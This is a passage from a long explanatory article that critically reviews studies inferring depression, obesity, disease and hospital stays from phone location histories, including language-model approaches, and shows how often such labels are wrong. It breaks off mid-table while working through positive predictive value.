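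All the students came from psychology classes at one university, and the researchers didn't test the network anywhere else. They also examined 152 kinds of trip, such as from a classroom to a supermarket, without adjusting for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make seven or eight of these look significant. The paper lists seven, although the researchers also required them to reach a minimum size. Boukhechba and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

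A depression model could just as easily have labeled the anxious students depressed, because they spent extra time at home. Boukhechba and colleagues suggest that timing might distinguish the two conditions. The anxious students stayed in mainly after classes, when going out was optional and likely to involve other people, while depression may reduce activity throughout the day. The study didn't compare the two directly.

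### What happens in a larger, more varied sample

Müller and colleagues applied the same procedure to both 57 students at one university and 5,262 people across the US. The second group included more people than all the studies that Terhorst and colleagues pooled. Everyone used MindDoc, an app that asks about mood up to three times a day. The researchers calculated 170 movement features from two weeks of data per person and trained models to detect at least mild depression.

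| AUC when the model used | 57 students | 5,262 people across the US |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Demographic details, such as age and gender | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Step counts | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| All of these | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The national movement model was trained on thousands of examples from across the country, but it distinguished people with depression barely better than chance (AUC 0.57) and slightly worse than a model that used only demographic details. Müller and colleagues trained a separate model for each sample, so the drop didn't come from applying a student model to people with different lives.

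To improve the predictions, the researchers trained separate models for narrower groups, such as women aged 16 to 25, but the average AUC was 0.52 and the best was 0.65. Grouping people with similar movement patterns didn't help, and neither did keeping only those with the most GPS readings. When they tested the national model on each group, its results for rural residents were repeatedly among the worst.

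Müller and colleagues suggest that movement is more informative about depression on a campus because students live under the same rules and routines. A student who stays in all week stands out from classmates with the same timetable. Across a country, someone who stays home for a week could equally be a remote worker, a new father or a person with severe depression.

The students' result may also have been partly luck. With 170 features and only 57 people, a model can easily find patterns that exist only in that group, and each test used only about 11 students. The researchers also collected the student data in spring 2020, when the pandemic may have disrupted normal movement. The national sample is biased too, because everyone in it had chosen to install a mood-tracking app and 60% were aged 18 to 25. A data broker's files probably cover an even more varied population.

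### Whether newer studies do better

Recent studies still find that depression detection algorithms often do poorly on new sets of data. GLOBEM, a benchmark for depression detection, tested 18 algorithms on four sets of data. When researchers trained an algorithm on some sets and tested it on another, many results were close to chance, according to *PULSE* (2026). *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (2025) describes depression models that did worse on the next year's students, even within one university, and better when some of the same people took part in both years. This suggests that the models had partly learned the habits of particular people.

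Few researchers test their models on an outside sample. Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*, reviewed 42 studies of phones and wearable devices, with a median of about 60 participants. Only one had done so. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* covers ten studies of people who were pregnant or had recently given birth, and none had tested a model this way.

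There is some evidence, though from only one university, that the average pattern is stable. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports that reduced mobility remained a sign of depression across four yearly groups of University of Washington students, 497 people in all. This is compatible with the failures above, because depressed students can move less on average every year and still overlap too much with other students for a model to tell which ones are depressed.

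Other sensors improve predictions, but so does asking people how they feel. In *Metaheuristic-optimized cross-modal attention networks for multimodal mental health assessment in college students*, a model that used activity, location, sound and sleep reached an AUC of 0.71 for depression. One that used only students' answers to short surveys from the previous week reached 0.74, and the two together reached 0.80. The students used for testing were not in the training data, but they came from the same study.

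A much larger test by the University of California, Los Angeles, and Apple is under way. It enrolled 4,539 people and collected up to a year of iPhone and Apple Watch data from each. *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* (Douglas, Congdon and colleagues, 2026) covers recruitment, symptoms and participation, and leaves the link between sensor data and symptoms for later analyses. According to the paper, the usefulness of this kind of sensing for mental health "has not yet been convincingly demonstrated".

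### Differences between people and changes within one person

The correlation between time spent at home and depression can differ depending on whether it is measured across people or within one person over time. The first measures whether people who spend more time at home are more depressed than other people, and the second measures whether a given person is more depressed in weeks when they spend more time at home than usual.

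Suppose Ruth spends 60% of her time at home in good weeks and 75% when she is depressed, while Tom always spends about 95% of his time at home and is never depressed. A company that labels people as depressed when they spend more than 90% of their time at home would label Tom every week and would never label Ruth. A doctor who knew Ruth's usual figure could notice the rise to 75%.

A company that labels strangers has to decide who in a large group is depressed, so it relies on differences between people. It might detect that Ruth is spending more time at home, but without earlier measurements of her mood, it can't tell what such a change usually means for her. A clinician monitoring a patient relies on changes in that person over time and can compare the phone's data with the patient's symptom scores.

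Evidence about changes within a person is scarcer. Terhorst and colleagues found only three such studies, whose methods differed too much to combine their results. *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy* found that adolescents in treatment had worse depression scores in weeks when they spent more time at home, but time at home was not significantly linked to differences in depression between adolescents. The association is weak over shorter periods. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* found that people felt slightly better after several hours in more varied places, but an increase of one standard deviation in variety went with an increase of only 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations in positive mood.

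Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, built a separate model for each of 11 patients from up to a year of daily ratings. The models used activity, sleep, heart rate, calls and other data, but not GPS. For eight of the 11 patients, the simpler type of model predicted ratings more accurately than the patient's own average did, by 0.05 to 1.23 points on a 20-point scale. The most useful signals differed from patient to patient, so a rule that works for one may be useless for another.

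Symptoms also change faster than a label might, so a label that was correct in January could easily be wrong by June. In the study by Douglas and colleagues, 89% of people who began above the usual cut-off for depression scored below it at least once during the year, after a drop of at least five points. Among those who began below it, 39% rose above it at least once by a similar margin.

### The case for clinical use

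Doctors have good reasons to want such measurements. Saeb and colleagues cite US figures showing that only 37% of people with depression receive treatment within a year of its onset, and that the median delay is eight years. Health services mostly wait for patients to come forward and describe their symptoms, but depression can leave people without the motivation or hope to do so. Questionnaires also depend on memory, whereas a phone can record behaviour every day with little effort from the patient.

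Monitoring people who already have a diagnosis is probably the most promising use. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* describes patients who moved less, stayed longer at each stop and had lower entropy when depressed than when their mood was stable. In a year-long study it cites, distance travelled and time spent in vehicles changed one to two weeks before a depressive or manic episode. That could give a clinic time to call the patient or review their medication.

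Location data could also support therapy directly. Treatment for social anxiety often includes planned outings to places the patient has been avoiding. Boukhechba and colleagues suggest that a phone could help the patient and therapist choose suitable occasions for these outings and see which outings took place. A therapist can also ask why a patient stayed at home, and may learn that the reason was a new baby or painting a bedroom rather than anxiety.

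Patients may be willing to take part for long periods. In the study by Douglas and colleagues, 73% of the people who enrolled completed the full year, as did 62% of those with the most severe symptoms at the start. Usable location data is harder to get. Laiou and colleagues could analyse only 38% of the people enrolled in their project, mainly because the others' GPS records were too sparse or imprecise. Detection helps only if treatment follows, and Saeb and colleagues note that screening alone does little to change how clinicians manage depression.

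## Labels about weight, diet and physical disease

Body weight seems easier than depression to infer from location history. Anyone can check it with scales and a tape measure, and people eat out and exercise at places that appear on maps. Ruth got the label "overweight" from one burger lunch, but a company with a year of her location history could count her visits to burger restaurants, gyms and parks.

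No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have predicted one person's weight or chronic disease from location alone. Recent studies test some of the assumptions behind such a prediction, for example that people who eat out more weigh more. The most striking result, from Los Angeles, is about neighbourhoods. Two older models made predictions about individuals, but they only predicted contact with a hospital.

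### From a restaurant visit to a person's weight

Ruth's label depends on the assumptions that the visits her phone recorded show how often she eats fast food and that people who often eat fast food are overweight.

Even counting visits to food outlets is difficult, because the total depends heavily on the size of the area drawn around each outlet. In *Use of individual Google Location History data to identify consumer encounters*, Oje, Amram and colleagues (2025) looked for these visits in the location histories of 357 people in Washington State. They drew a circle around each outlet, set at 25 metres for restaurants, and counted stays of between 3 minutes and 3 hours, which gave 156,405 visits. Shrinking the circles by 10 metres reduced the count to about 78,000, and enlarging them by 10 metres raised it to more than 253,000.

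Google's software had also logged visits for the same people. For limited-service restaurants, the category that includes fast food, Oje and colleagues found 23,008 visits and Google found 9,127, but only 212 visits appeared in both lists. Some of the mismatch may come from how the researchers matched restaurant names. Still, two companies with the same coordinates could reach very different conclusions about how often a person eats fast food.

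The second assumption fails for many people even when their diet is known. *Convenience-Oriented Dietary Behavioral Patterns Across BMI Classes in University Students* reports that 38.0% of students who often ate fast food were overweight or obese, compared with 14.9% of those who rarely did. A rule that labelled every frequent eater "overweight" would still be wrong about 62% of them, and the label is stigmatised.

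Kinjo, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-home activity participation associated with body mass index and muscle mass*, tested the link between outings and weight more directly. They weighed and measured 1,118 people aged 50 or over in Singapore and recorded their outings for two weeks. Nearly all used a phone app that logged their locations and prompted them to enter the purpose of each stop, so the researchers didn't have to guess why someone had gone out.

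Kinjo and colleagues found no significant link between BMI and the number of stops for dining, grocery shopping, exercise or recreation when they tested each separately. Each extra meal out was associated with a BMI only 0.02 points higher, which could easily be chance. The link with dining out became significant only when the researchers adjusted for more than 20 other factors, including muscle mass, walking speed and whether people felt they had enough money. A company that has only coordinates can't make most of those adjustments. The link might be stronger for fast food or among younger people, since the researchers counted every kind of meal out and their participants were mostly in good health.

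Walking is a more promising signal than eating. *Smartphone Google Location History* (Amram, Oje and colleagues, 2025) used histories from the same 357 people, covering an average of 52 months each. Google's software had sorted their trips into walking, driving, cycling and running. To check the sorting, 25 participants wore motion sensors, which registered more than six times as much movement on walking trips as on vehicle trips.

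Amram and colleagues found that people who walked more were less likely to be obese. More minutes of walking per month multiplied the odds of obesity (the chance of being obese divided by the chance of not being obese) by 0.78, a figure called the odds ratio. In a group where 30% of people are obese, multiplying the odds by 0.78 would bring the share down to 25%. They didn't test whether walking could identify which people were obese. The link may also run the other way, because extra weight can make walking harder.

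### Fast-food visits in Los Angeles County

Much larger numbers are available for Los Angeles County, where researchers compared the movements of 243,644 phones with a health survey of 8,036 adults. The phones and the survey were not linked person by person. Nobody knew what any phone's owner weighed or where any survey respondent had been. The researchers connected the two through neighbourhoods:

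1. They found stops of at least five minutes and matched each one to the nearest place within 200 metres. This gave 14.5 million visits to food outlets over six months in 2016 and 2017. Visits to a listed set of chains, such as McDonald's and Taco Bell, counted as fast food.
2. For each phone, they calculated how often the observed parts of the day (morning, midday and evening) included a fast-food visit. They also calculated what share of all visits to food outlets were to fast-food outlets.
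3. They averaged both figures over all the phones with homes in the same neighbourhood. The median neighbourhood had 27,499 residents and 468 phones in the sample.
4. They gave each survey respondent the averages for the neighbourhood where that person lived.

In its 2011 survey, the county had asked people about their health and how often they ate fast food. After excluding incomplete answers and rural areas, the researchers had 5,447 respondents in 247 neighbourhoods. They put the neighbourhood averages on a scale from 0 to 10 and adjusted for each respondent's age, gender, ethnicity, education and income.

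| Measure | Comparison | Odds of obesity (95% confidence interval) | Odds of diabetes (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood: parts of the day with a fast-food visit | One step up the scale | 16% higher (12 to 21) | 15% higher (9 to 21) |
| Neighbourhood: fast food as a share of food visits | One step up the scale | 13% higher (10 to 17) | 11% higher (7 to 16) |
| Respondent's own account | Fast food at least weekly, compared with never | 63% higher (34 to 99) | 39% higher (8 to 81) |

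The rows use different units, so the percentages can't show which measure is best. The researchers instead scored how well a model with each measure fitted the survey data. The models with neighbourhood measures both fitted much better than the one with self-reports. For obesity, the probability that the self-report model was the best of the three was below one in a million.

Surprisingly, the movements of strangers predict someone's weight better than that person's own description of their diet. One reason may be that people misremember or understate what they eat, while phones record visits for months. Another is that the neighbourhood averages probably reflect more than fast food. The researchers suggest that they may also reflect other local risks, such as deprivation. The models accounted for each respondent's income but not for how poor the surrounding area was.

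A better fit also doesn't mean the model can be used to identify who is obese. In the survey, 24.8% of respondents were obese. One step up the scale, which raises the odds by 16%, would increase that to about 28%. Five steps would increase it to roughly 41%, so most people in such a neighbourhood would still not be obese.

### Why a neighbourhood average does not describe one resident

Suppose Ruth lives in Northfield, an invented neighbourhood whose residents visit fast-food restaurants more often than people in nearby Southfield. Each has 100 adults.

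| | Northfield | Southfield |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who eat fast food weekly | 50 | 20 |
| Adults who are obese | 40 | 20 |
| Obese among weekly eaters | 20 of 50 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Obese among everyone else | 20 of 50 (40%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

The neighbourhood with more fast-food visits has twice as much obesity. Yet within each neighbourhood, people who eat fast food weekly are no more likely to be obese than people who don't. Something else, such as low incomes or long working hours, could be raising both figures in Northfield. A company that saw only the averages might treat Ruth's burger lunches as evidence about her weight, which they are not in this example. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy.

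Across both neighbourhoods, 60 of 200 adults are obese, so learning that Ruth lives in Northfield raises the estimated chance that she is obese from 30% to 40%. Such information might help a health department decide where to open a clinic, or an insurer set prices for a whole area. But labelling every adult in Northfield "obese" would be wrong for 60 of the 100 adults there and miss the 20 obese adults in Southfield.

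The Los Angeles researchers acknowledge the risk of this fallacy but argue that people in the same neighbourhood have similar habits. Their figures support this less strongly than the researchers suggest. They report that the share of day-parts with a fast-food visit had a typical variance of 0.7% within a neighbourhood, and describe this as much smaller than the differences between neighbourhoods, whose averages ran from 1% to 13%. But variance is a squared quantity. If the 0.7% means 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 8 percentage points, which is larger than the typical neighbourhood average of 4.3%. Neighbours would then differ widely in how often they eat fast food.

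Phone data may also add little to what a census shows about an area. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Deriving neighborhood-level diet and physical activity measurements*, estimated obesity rates for 3,019 small areas in New York, Los Angeles and Buffalo. In New York, a standard statistical model using census data such as income, education and ethnicity accounted for 86.1% of the variation between areas. Adding visits to fast-food restaurants, gyms and parks raised this to 86.9%. In Los Angeles it rose from 96.3% to 96.4%. Zhou and colleagues think phone data could be more useful in countries without a detailed census. In American cities, a weight label built on local averages would largely repeat what is already known about an area's poverty and ethnic make-up.

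Counting the restaurants near someone's home is an even cruder method. Oje and colleagues found that only 10% of visits to limited-service restaurants took place within a kilometre of the person's home. *Food Environment and Childhood Overweight/Obesity*, a systematic review, includes a study of 9,736 UK children in which each additional fast-food outlet in a child's local authority district multiplied the odds of being overweight at age 11 or 12 by 1.0006. The result was statistically significant, but 100 more outlets would raise the odds by only about 6%.

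### Guessing which hospital department a person will visit

In *HealthWalks*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2020) tried to label individuals. They recruited people through questionnaires at 11 hospitals in Beijing and, with the participants' permission, obtained two months of records from the operator China Mobile. The records showed which cell tower each phone connected to whenever its owner called, texted or used data. After they checked the questionnaires, 747 people remained.

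The model had to place each person in one of eight classes. There were 185 healthy people and 562 patients, whose "disease" was the hospital department they had visited: endocrinology (101), cardiology (99), neurology (87), birth (83), dental (78), orthopaedics (59) or mental health (55). Endocrinology covers thyroid disorders as well as diabetes, so a correct answer of "endocrinology" would not reveal whether a patient had diabetes. The birth class covers pregnancy, which is not a disease.

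The software generated 1,032 features from each person's movements, the kinds of places around the towers, and the person's age, gender, education and income. The operator supplied age and gender, along with average phone spending. The best model achieved a micro-F1 of 40.29%, which is the same as its accuracy because each person received exactly one label. It labeled 301 of the 747 people correctly. Calling everyone "healthy" would have been correct for 185, or 24.8%.

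| What the model used | People classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing, always guessing "healthy" | 24.8% |
| Five standard movement measures and the places near home | 26.2% |
| Personal details only | 32.1% |
| Automatically generated movement features | 32.3% |
| The same, plus kinds of places | 35.7% |
| Movement, places and personal details | 40.3% |

Location therefore contained some information about people's health. Location alone gave the right class for 35.7% of people, slightly more than age, gender, education and income did. The 40.3% may be slightly too high, though. The final model used 750 features for 747 people, and the researchers chose 750 because it scored best in the same kind of test they used to report the results.

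Such a model could also appear to recognize disease when it is only detecting the hospital visit. Lin and colleagues guarded against this by using only records from before a patient's first visit, and hospitals were not among their ten categories of place. Earlier appointments elsewhere could still have affected the movement features. The cut-off may also have created a difference between the groups that had nothing to do with disease. If healthy people kept their full two months of records while patients' records stopped early, the healthy group would tend to show more places and longer maximum distances just because they were tracked for longer. Healthy people did have the highest entropy and the greatest maximum distance from home.

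Some labels were much more reliable than others. According to the paper, 56% of the people the model labelled healthy were healthy, compared with 41% for cardiology, 36% for endocrinology and 13% for orthopaedics. Three-quarters of the sample were patients, so a disease label was more likely to be right than it would be among ordinary phone owners.

Many conditions are associated with similar location patterns. The median entropy was 7.49 for mental health patients, 7.53 for endocrinology patients and 7.70 for people in the birth group, against 8.84 for healthy people. The low entropy that a depression model uses as a sign of low mood could therefore come from someone who has a thyroid disorder or is pregnant. Frequent visits to sports venues raised the predicted likelihood of a dental visit, which is harder to explain. Lin and colleagues suggest this might reflect sports injuries or dehydration.

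Lin and colleagues say their results are not good enough to classify patients accurately. They propose using the predictions to suggest which medical checks a person might need, and to estimate health across a district. They also warn that carelessly disclosing location histories could expose people's health conditions.

### Predicting hospital stays from daily routines

In *Social Determinants of Health*, a February 2022 working paper, Macha, Li and Foutz predicted which individuals would later be hospitalised. They used 45 million location records collected through phone apps and analysed 4,528 people in Baltimore and 6,114 in Washington, D.C.

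The researchers sorted places into 15 groups, such as work, restaurants and fitness, and divided the day into ten time slots. They used a method designed to find topics in documents, treating each person as an author, each day as a document, and each activity, such as "restaurant, 2 to 5 p.m.", as a word. Activities that tended to appear together formed a "lifestyle". In Baltimore the method found five weekday lifestyles and four weekend ones.

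In Baltimore, 2.45% of people had what the researchers counted as a hospital stay during two months of 2019. The rate was 1.49% among people who worked early and exercised in the evening, and 4.95% among those with a busy, irregular working week and little exercise. That is about twice the overall rate, but about 95% of this last group had no such stay.

A neural network combined the lifestyles with daily activities, distances travelled, access to services and census data. It used records from 2018 to predict stays in 2019, with an AUC of 0.85 in Baltimore and 0.87 in Washington. Without the lifestyles and daily activities, the AUCs were 0.72 and 0.74.

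These scores are high, but hospital stays are rare, so the researchers also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over different thresholds. It was 0.28 in Baltimore, about 11 times what random guessing would achieve, but on average more than seven in ten of the people flagged would not have had a hospital stay.

The bigger problem is that the researchers had no medical records and inferred hospital stays from phone locations. They counted a stay when a phone spent at least four hours of a day at a medical facility, including at least two between midnight and 5 a.m. They would therefore count a visitor who sat up all night beside her father's hospital bed as a patient, and miss a patient who left the phone at home.

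The researchers excluded people whose workplace was a medical facility, but their method could miss night staff. Like the depression studies, it inferred home from where a phone spent the night, so a night nurse's hospital could be labelled as home and the nurse's flat as work. The nurse would then stay in the study and appear to be a patient. Time at hospitals was also an input, so the model could learn that people who spent nights there in 2018 did so again in 2019. Some of its success may therefore come from identifying staff and regular visitors, but there is no way to tell how much without medical records.

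Macha and colleagues conclude that lifestyle matters more than socio-economic factors, but they measured lifestyle for each person and used neighbourhood figures for income and age. A student and a retired neighbour would have been given the same median age, even though the paper cites US hospitalisation rates of 455.7 stays per 1,000 people aged 85 and over and 17.1 per 1,000 children aged 1 to 17. Someone who stays at home on weekdays may be at higher risk because they are 80, in which case their "lifestyle" is mainly a clue to their age.

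The model's inputs also included the label "unhealthy". One of the 15 groups of places was called "unhealthy activities" and consisted of casinos, liquor stores, bars, nightclubs and places selling cigarettes. More time at these places was associated with a higher chance of a recorded hospital stay. But hours that someone spent working in a bar or dancing at a nightclub would count as "unhealthy" even if they didn't drink or smoke.

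### Distance travelled as a sign of general health

A broader health label could come from how far a person travels. Researchers on ageing use the term "life space" for where and how often someone goes. *Objectively Measured Life Space Using Participants' Mobile Phones* (Odden, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that life space predicts physical function, cognition and death among older adults. The study itself tested whether people's iPhones could measure life space, using an app that recorded the movements of 82 Americans aged 65 or over for two weeks. Of these, 76 supplied data on all 14 days.

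The measurement worked, but the study didn't test whether it could identify illness, and it excluded people who were housebound. Life space also varied greatly for reasons that may have little to do with health. Participants with incomes above $75,000 a year covered a median area of 145.5 square kilometres, compared with 25.5 for those with lower incomes. Total distance over the two weeks ranged from 39 to 31,743 kilometres. A company that compared people with one another could easily mistake low income for poor health.

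## Language models that read location data

Lin and colleagues had to train their model on hundreds of people whose health they already knew. A general language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can produce a health label without any such examples because it has already learned from huge amounts of text what dialysis is, what happens in church halls on weekday evenings and how depressed people tend to behave. The survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026) describes such knowledge of places and everyday activities as a useful starting point for interpreting people's movements.

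The same model can answer questions about any trait. A company can use it to look for people with diabetes one week and pregnant women the next, without new training data or a hand-written table of rules like TrackingAdvisor's. The model also gives a fluent explanation with its answer, whereas most classifiers give only a label or a score.

No published study appears to have measured how accurately a language model infers health from a real location history alone. The closest studies infer age and income instead of health, add data about sleep and phone use, or use only the phone's current position.

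### From coordinates to a diary

Language models work better with words than with columns of coordinates, so a location history first has to be turned into text. *HiCoTraj* (Xie, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) converts stay points and the places matched to them into a weekly diary that lists the place, date, times and type of activity for each stop. It adds summaries, such as the average number of activities on weekdays and at weekends. An entry for Ruth might read "Monday, 7:15 to 11:30 (255 minutes): dialysis clinic, healthcare".

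The language model then works in three stages. It lists facts from the diary without interpreting them, describes the lifestyle they suggest, and finally picks a category, such as an income bracket. It also rates its confidence from 1 to 5, gives reasons and ranks the alternatives.

If the software had matched Ruth's clinic visits to the bakery next door, the diary would record four-hour stays there, and the model would have to explain them.

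Xie and colleagues tested two small language models on 6,000 simulated people from NUMOSIM, a synthetic dataset, although the abstract describes the data as real-world.

| Trait | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Picking a category at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 categories) | 44.2% | 36.6% | 25.0% |
| Income (6 categories) | 29.3% | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| Education (5 categories) | 25.4% | 23.8% | 20.0% |

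Both models beat random guessing, but always choosing the largest group might have done as well, and Xie and colleagues don't report how accurate that would be. They attribute the low F1 scores for income, 0.13 and 0.14, to poor results for the less common groups. They call the approach competitive with a model trained on labelled examples, but that model reached about 68% accuracy on one of the three traits, while the best result for a language model was 44%.

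Newer and larger models would probably do better. But simulated people behave as the simulator's designers expect, so a language model with similar assumptions about how rich or old people live could score higher on them than on real people. The study is even weaker evidence about health. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, supported the work, which shows official interest in such methods.

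### Mental health without training examples

*OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether students' depression and anxiety had improved, stayed the same or worsened over a period of at least 50 days. The model received two weeks of phone and wearable data from each end of the period, covering sleep, physical activity, mobility and phone use. It also received the student's questionnaire answers from the start, but no examples from other students.

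In this system, four copies of the model each describe the changes in one type of behaviour, guided by a summary of published research. A fifth combines the descriptions, and a sixth estimates how the student would now answer the questionnaire.

| Share of students classified correctly | Depression, GLOBEM (124) | Depression, Dartmouth (40) | Anxiety, GLOBEM (124) | Anxiety, Dartmouth (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
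| Always guessing "stable" | 45% | 40% | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 45% | 40% | 42% | 33% |
| Best trained model | 47% | 48% | 44% | 47% |
| OAK-Mind | 56% | 52% | 45% | 48% |

In its best result, for depression in the GLOBEM data, OAK-Mind classified about 14 more of the 124 students correctly than always guessing "stable" would have. For anxiety, it was only one percentage point ahead of the best trained model. When Ji and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 directly, it scored the same as always guessing "stable" on every measure in three of the four tests, presumably because it nearly always answered "stable".

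A company that bought strangers' location histories would have neither the sleep data nor the initial questionnaire. Ji and colleagues didn't test mobility on its own, so its contribution is unknown. They also counted any change in the questionnaire score as an improvement or a decline, even if it was too small to matter clinically.

Trained models can still do better when they have enough examples. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared them with language models on data from 215 students in the same Dartmouth project. The models predicted the severity of a student's symptoms from the previous week's phone data. The best trained model had an average F1 score of 0.58 across four levels of severity, and the language models, including GPT-4.1, generally scored lower. Feng and colleagues attribute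 this to the language models' difficulty with numbers and with changes over time.

The two studies are compatible because Feng and colleagues trained their models on earlier records from the same students they tested, while Ji and colleagues tested on new students and had at most 290 training examples. Language models may therefore be most useful to those who have no health data about the people being labelled, including many buyers of location data.

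### PRIVA-SEE: guesses from an ordinary phone

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on people's own phones, though the test did not use location histories. The researchers built PRIVA-SEE, an app that simulates what an advertising company could learn through ordinary app permissions, and paid 465 US adults $15 each to install it and rate the results.

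The app collected up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, up to 5,000 contacts, 10 photos and the phone's current location. It did not collect past locations, although it used positions stored in photos to help choose which photos to send. The results therefore don't measure what a model can infer from a location history. If Ruth had opened the app at a client's office, it would have collected that one position and no record of her mornings at the clinic.

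Two of Meta's Llama models drafted inferences from the data. For each participant, the system then selected the five that seemed most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Of the about 2,325 inferences selected, 8.5% concerned medical conditions and 2.6% concerned mental health. Another ten concerned substance abuse, and six concerned reproductive health.

| Participants' rating of the inference | Share |
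|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

These ratings cover all topics, including hobbies and income, so they don't show how often the health labels were right. Almost a quarter of the inferences were also about the user "or someone close to them", which made them easier to get right. If Ruth's calendar listed her father's appointments for kidney disease, the statement "you or someone close to you has kidney disease" would be true. But if a company recorded this as "kidney disease" under Ruth's name, the label would be false.

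The models cited location in 36.3% of their explanations, more often than any other type of data. Photos came last, at 15.1%. But the inferences were most accurate when the explanation mentioned area codes (62.3%), calendar entries (59.3%), contacts (53.9%) or screenshots (52.9%). Location isn't among these four, so inferences that cited it were presumably accurate less than 52.9% of the time.

One reason may be that a single position mainly reveals a neighbourhood. The models inferred one participant's religion from the number of church members in the area, and another's ethnicity from the local population. Both guesses were right, but the same reasoning would label everyone in Northfield "obese". The current position can also mislead. One participant was in a doctor's office, which the model misidentified as their home.

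The published examples of health inferences came mostly from data other than location. The model inferred that one participant took medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from a calendar entry celebrating two months on the drug. It inferred a connection to rheumatoid arthritis from the name of a clinic in another participant's contacts. Location contributed to an inference about a child's genetic condition, but the main evidence was a contact at a genetics clinic.

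A third of the errors that participants explained in an inference or its reasoning were false assumptions about income. Another 18.7% involved the wrong time, such as treating something in the past as current, and 11.9% involved the wrong person, such as labeling Ruth with her father's disease.

Radway and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on what companies could do, because they used free models, little data and about three minutes of computing per person. They also note that data brokers already work with less accurate labels. More data would probably allow more detailed inferences, but not necessarily more accurate ones, as with repeat visits to a clinic. The sample may be unusual, since about half of the eligible people declined to take part.

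Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate inference made them uncomfortable, they usually said the information was private. One person didn't want an app to reveal who in their life was recovering from addiction.

After the study, participants were less comfortable sharing all four types of data, especially photos, and 52% said they would change how they grant permissions. When Boutet and Morel showed students inferences from location traces, 47% intended to reduce apps' access. Neither figure shows how many people changed their settings. Radway and colleagues recommend that permission requests explain what an app could infer from the data as well as why it requests them.

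### When the explanation is better than the guess

An explanation can make a label more convincing without making it more likely to be true. Suppose a company gave Ruth's diary to a language model and received this invented reply:

> She attends a dialysis clinic three mornings a week and stays at home all weekend. This suggests advanced kidney disease, with fatigue and possibly depression.

Both diagnoses are wrong, even though the stops are in the record and the medical reasoning is sound, since kidney failure does cause fatigue. Because the reply reads like the opinion of someone who has studied her case, it is less obviously an estimate than a depression score of 0.6.

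The model's reasoning may also contribute little to its answer. When Xie and colleagues removed the stage in which the model lists facts, its accuracy on income fell from 29.3% to 28.9%. Removing only the stage in which it interprets the person's lifestyle lowered accuracy to 29.0%. The complete version would give the reader a much fuller explanation, but its guesses were hardly more accurate.

The same evidence can also support opposite conclusions. Ji and colleagues describe a student whose sleep had worsened while activity and mobility had partly improved. OAK-Mind treated the changes as mixed and correctly predicted that the student's depression score was stable. A version that used one copy of the model for all four types of behaviour wrongly predicted that the depression would worsen, with the explanation that the daytime improvements "do not outweigh the sleep deterioration". Someone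 who saw only that explanation would have little reason to question it.

An online annotation tool shows what language models inferred from what appears to be one person's Google location history for 2017. The tool is not a published study and gives no accuracy figures.

| Page | Health inference | Evidence given | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, *LLAMA3.2* | Mobility problems or disability | Very long stays at two places | Low |
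| January, *QWEN3* | No direct evidence of a condition | No visits to healthcare facilities | Low |
| June, *LLAMA3.2* | Moderate fitness | Cycling and skiing | High |
| November, *LLAMA3.2* | Sedentary lifestyle or limited mobility | Short stops at supermarkets | Low |

The Llama model used long stays as evidence of limited mobility in January and short stops as evidence of it in November. If both count as evidence, almost any location history could support the label. The person could have been injured in January and recovered by June, but Qwen3 found no sign of a health problem in January. The low confidence ratings are appropriate, but they don't protect anyone if a company stores the label without them.

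*MobQA* (2025) tested language models with questions about movement data and found that some models retrieved facts well but had trouble recognising activities and interpreting complex behaviour. A model can therefore correctly report that Ruth's phone stayed at home for 44 hours but give the wrong reason, so checking the facts in an explanation against the record isn't enough.

Explanations are useful when the person reading them knows the facts, as TrackingAdvisor's users did. Ji and colleagues suggest that a person could say, for example, that they had been going out less because of an injury. But they haven't tested whether OAK-Mind's explanations accurately describe the data or help people spot mistakes.

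PRIVA-SEE's participants could compare the explanations with their own lives. Their ratings of an inference correlated with their ratings of its reasoning (0.59), so they tended to reject both together. An insurer or advertiser that receives the same explanation about a stranger can't check it against that person's life.

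## How often a label is wrong, and for whom

An insurer or advertiser that buys health labels can estimate what share of them are false, even though it can't ask Ruth whether hers is true. To do so, it needs the model's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the condition.

### Why labels for rare conditions are usually wrong

The share of labels that are true is the positive predictive value. Sensitivity times the base rate gives the correct labels, as a share of everyone. The false labels come from people without the condition, so their share is (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). Therefore:

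Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a company runs a model with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity on 1,000 people. The figures are illustrative.

| | Depression, base rate 8% | Obesity, base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
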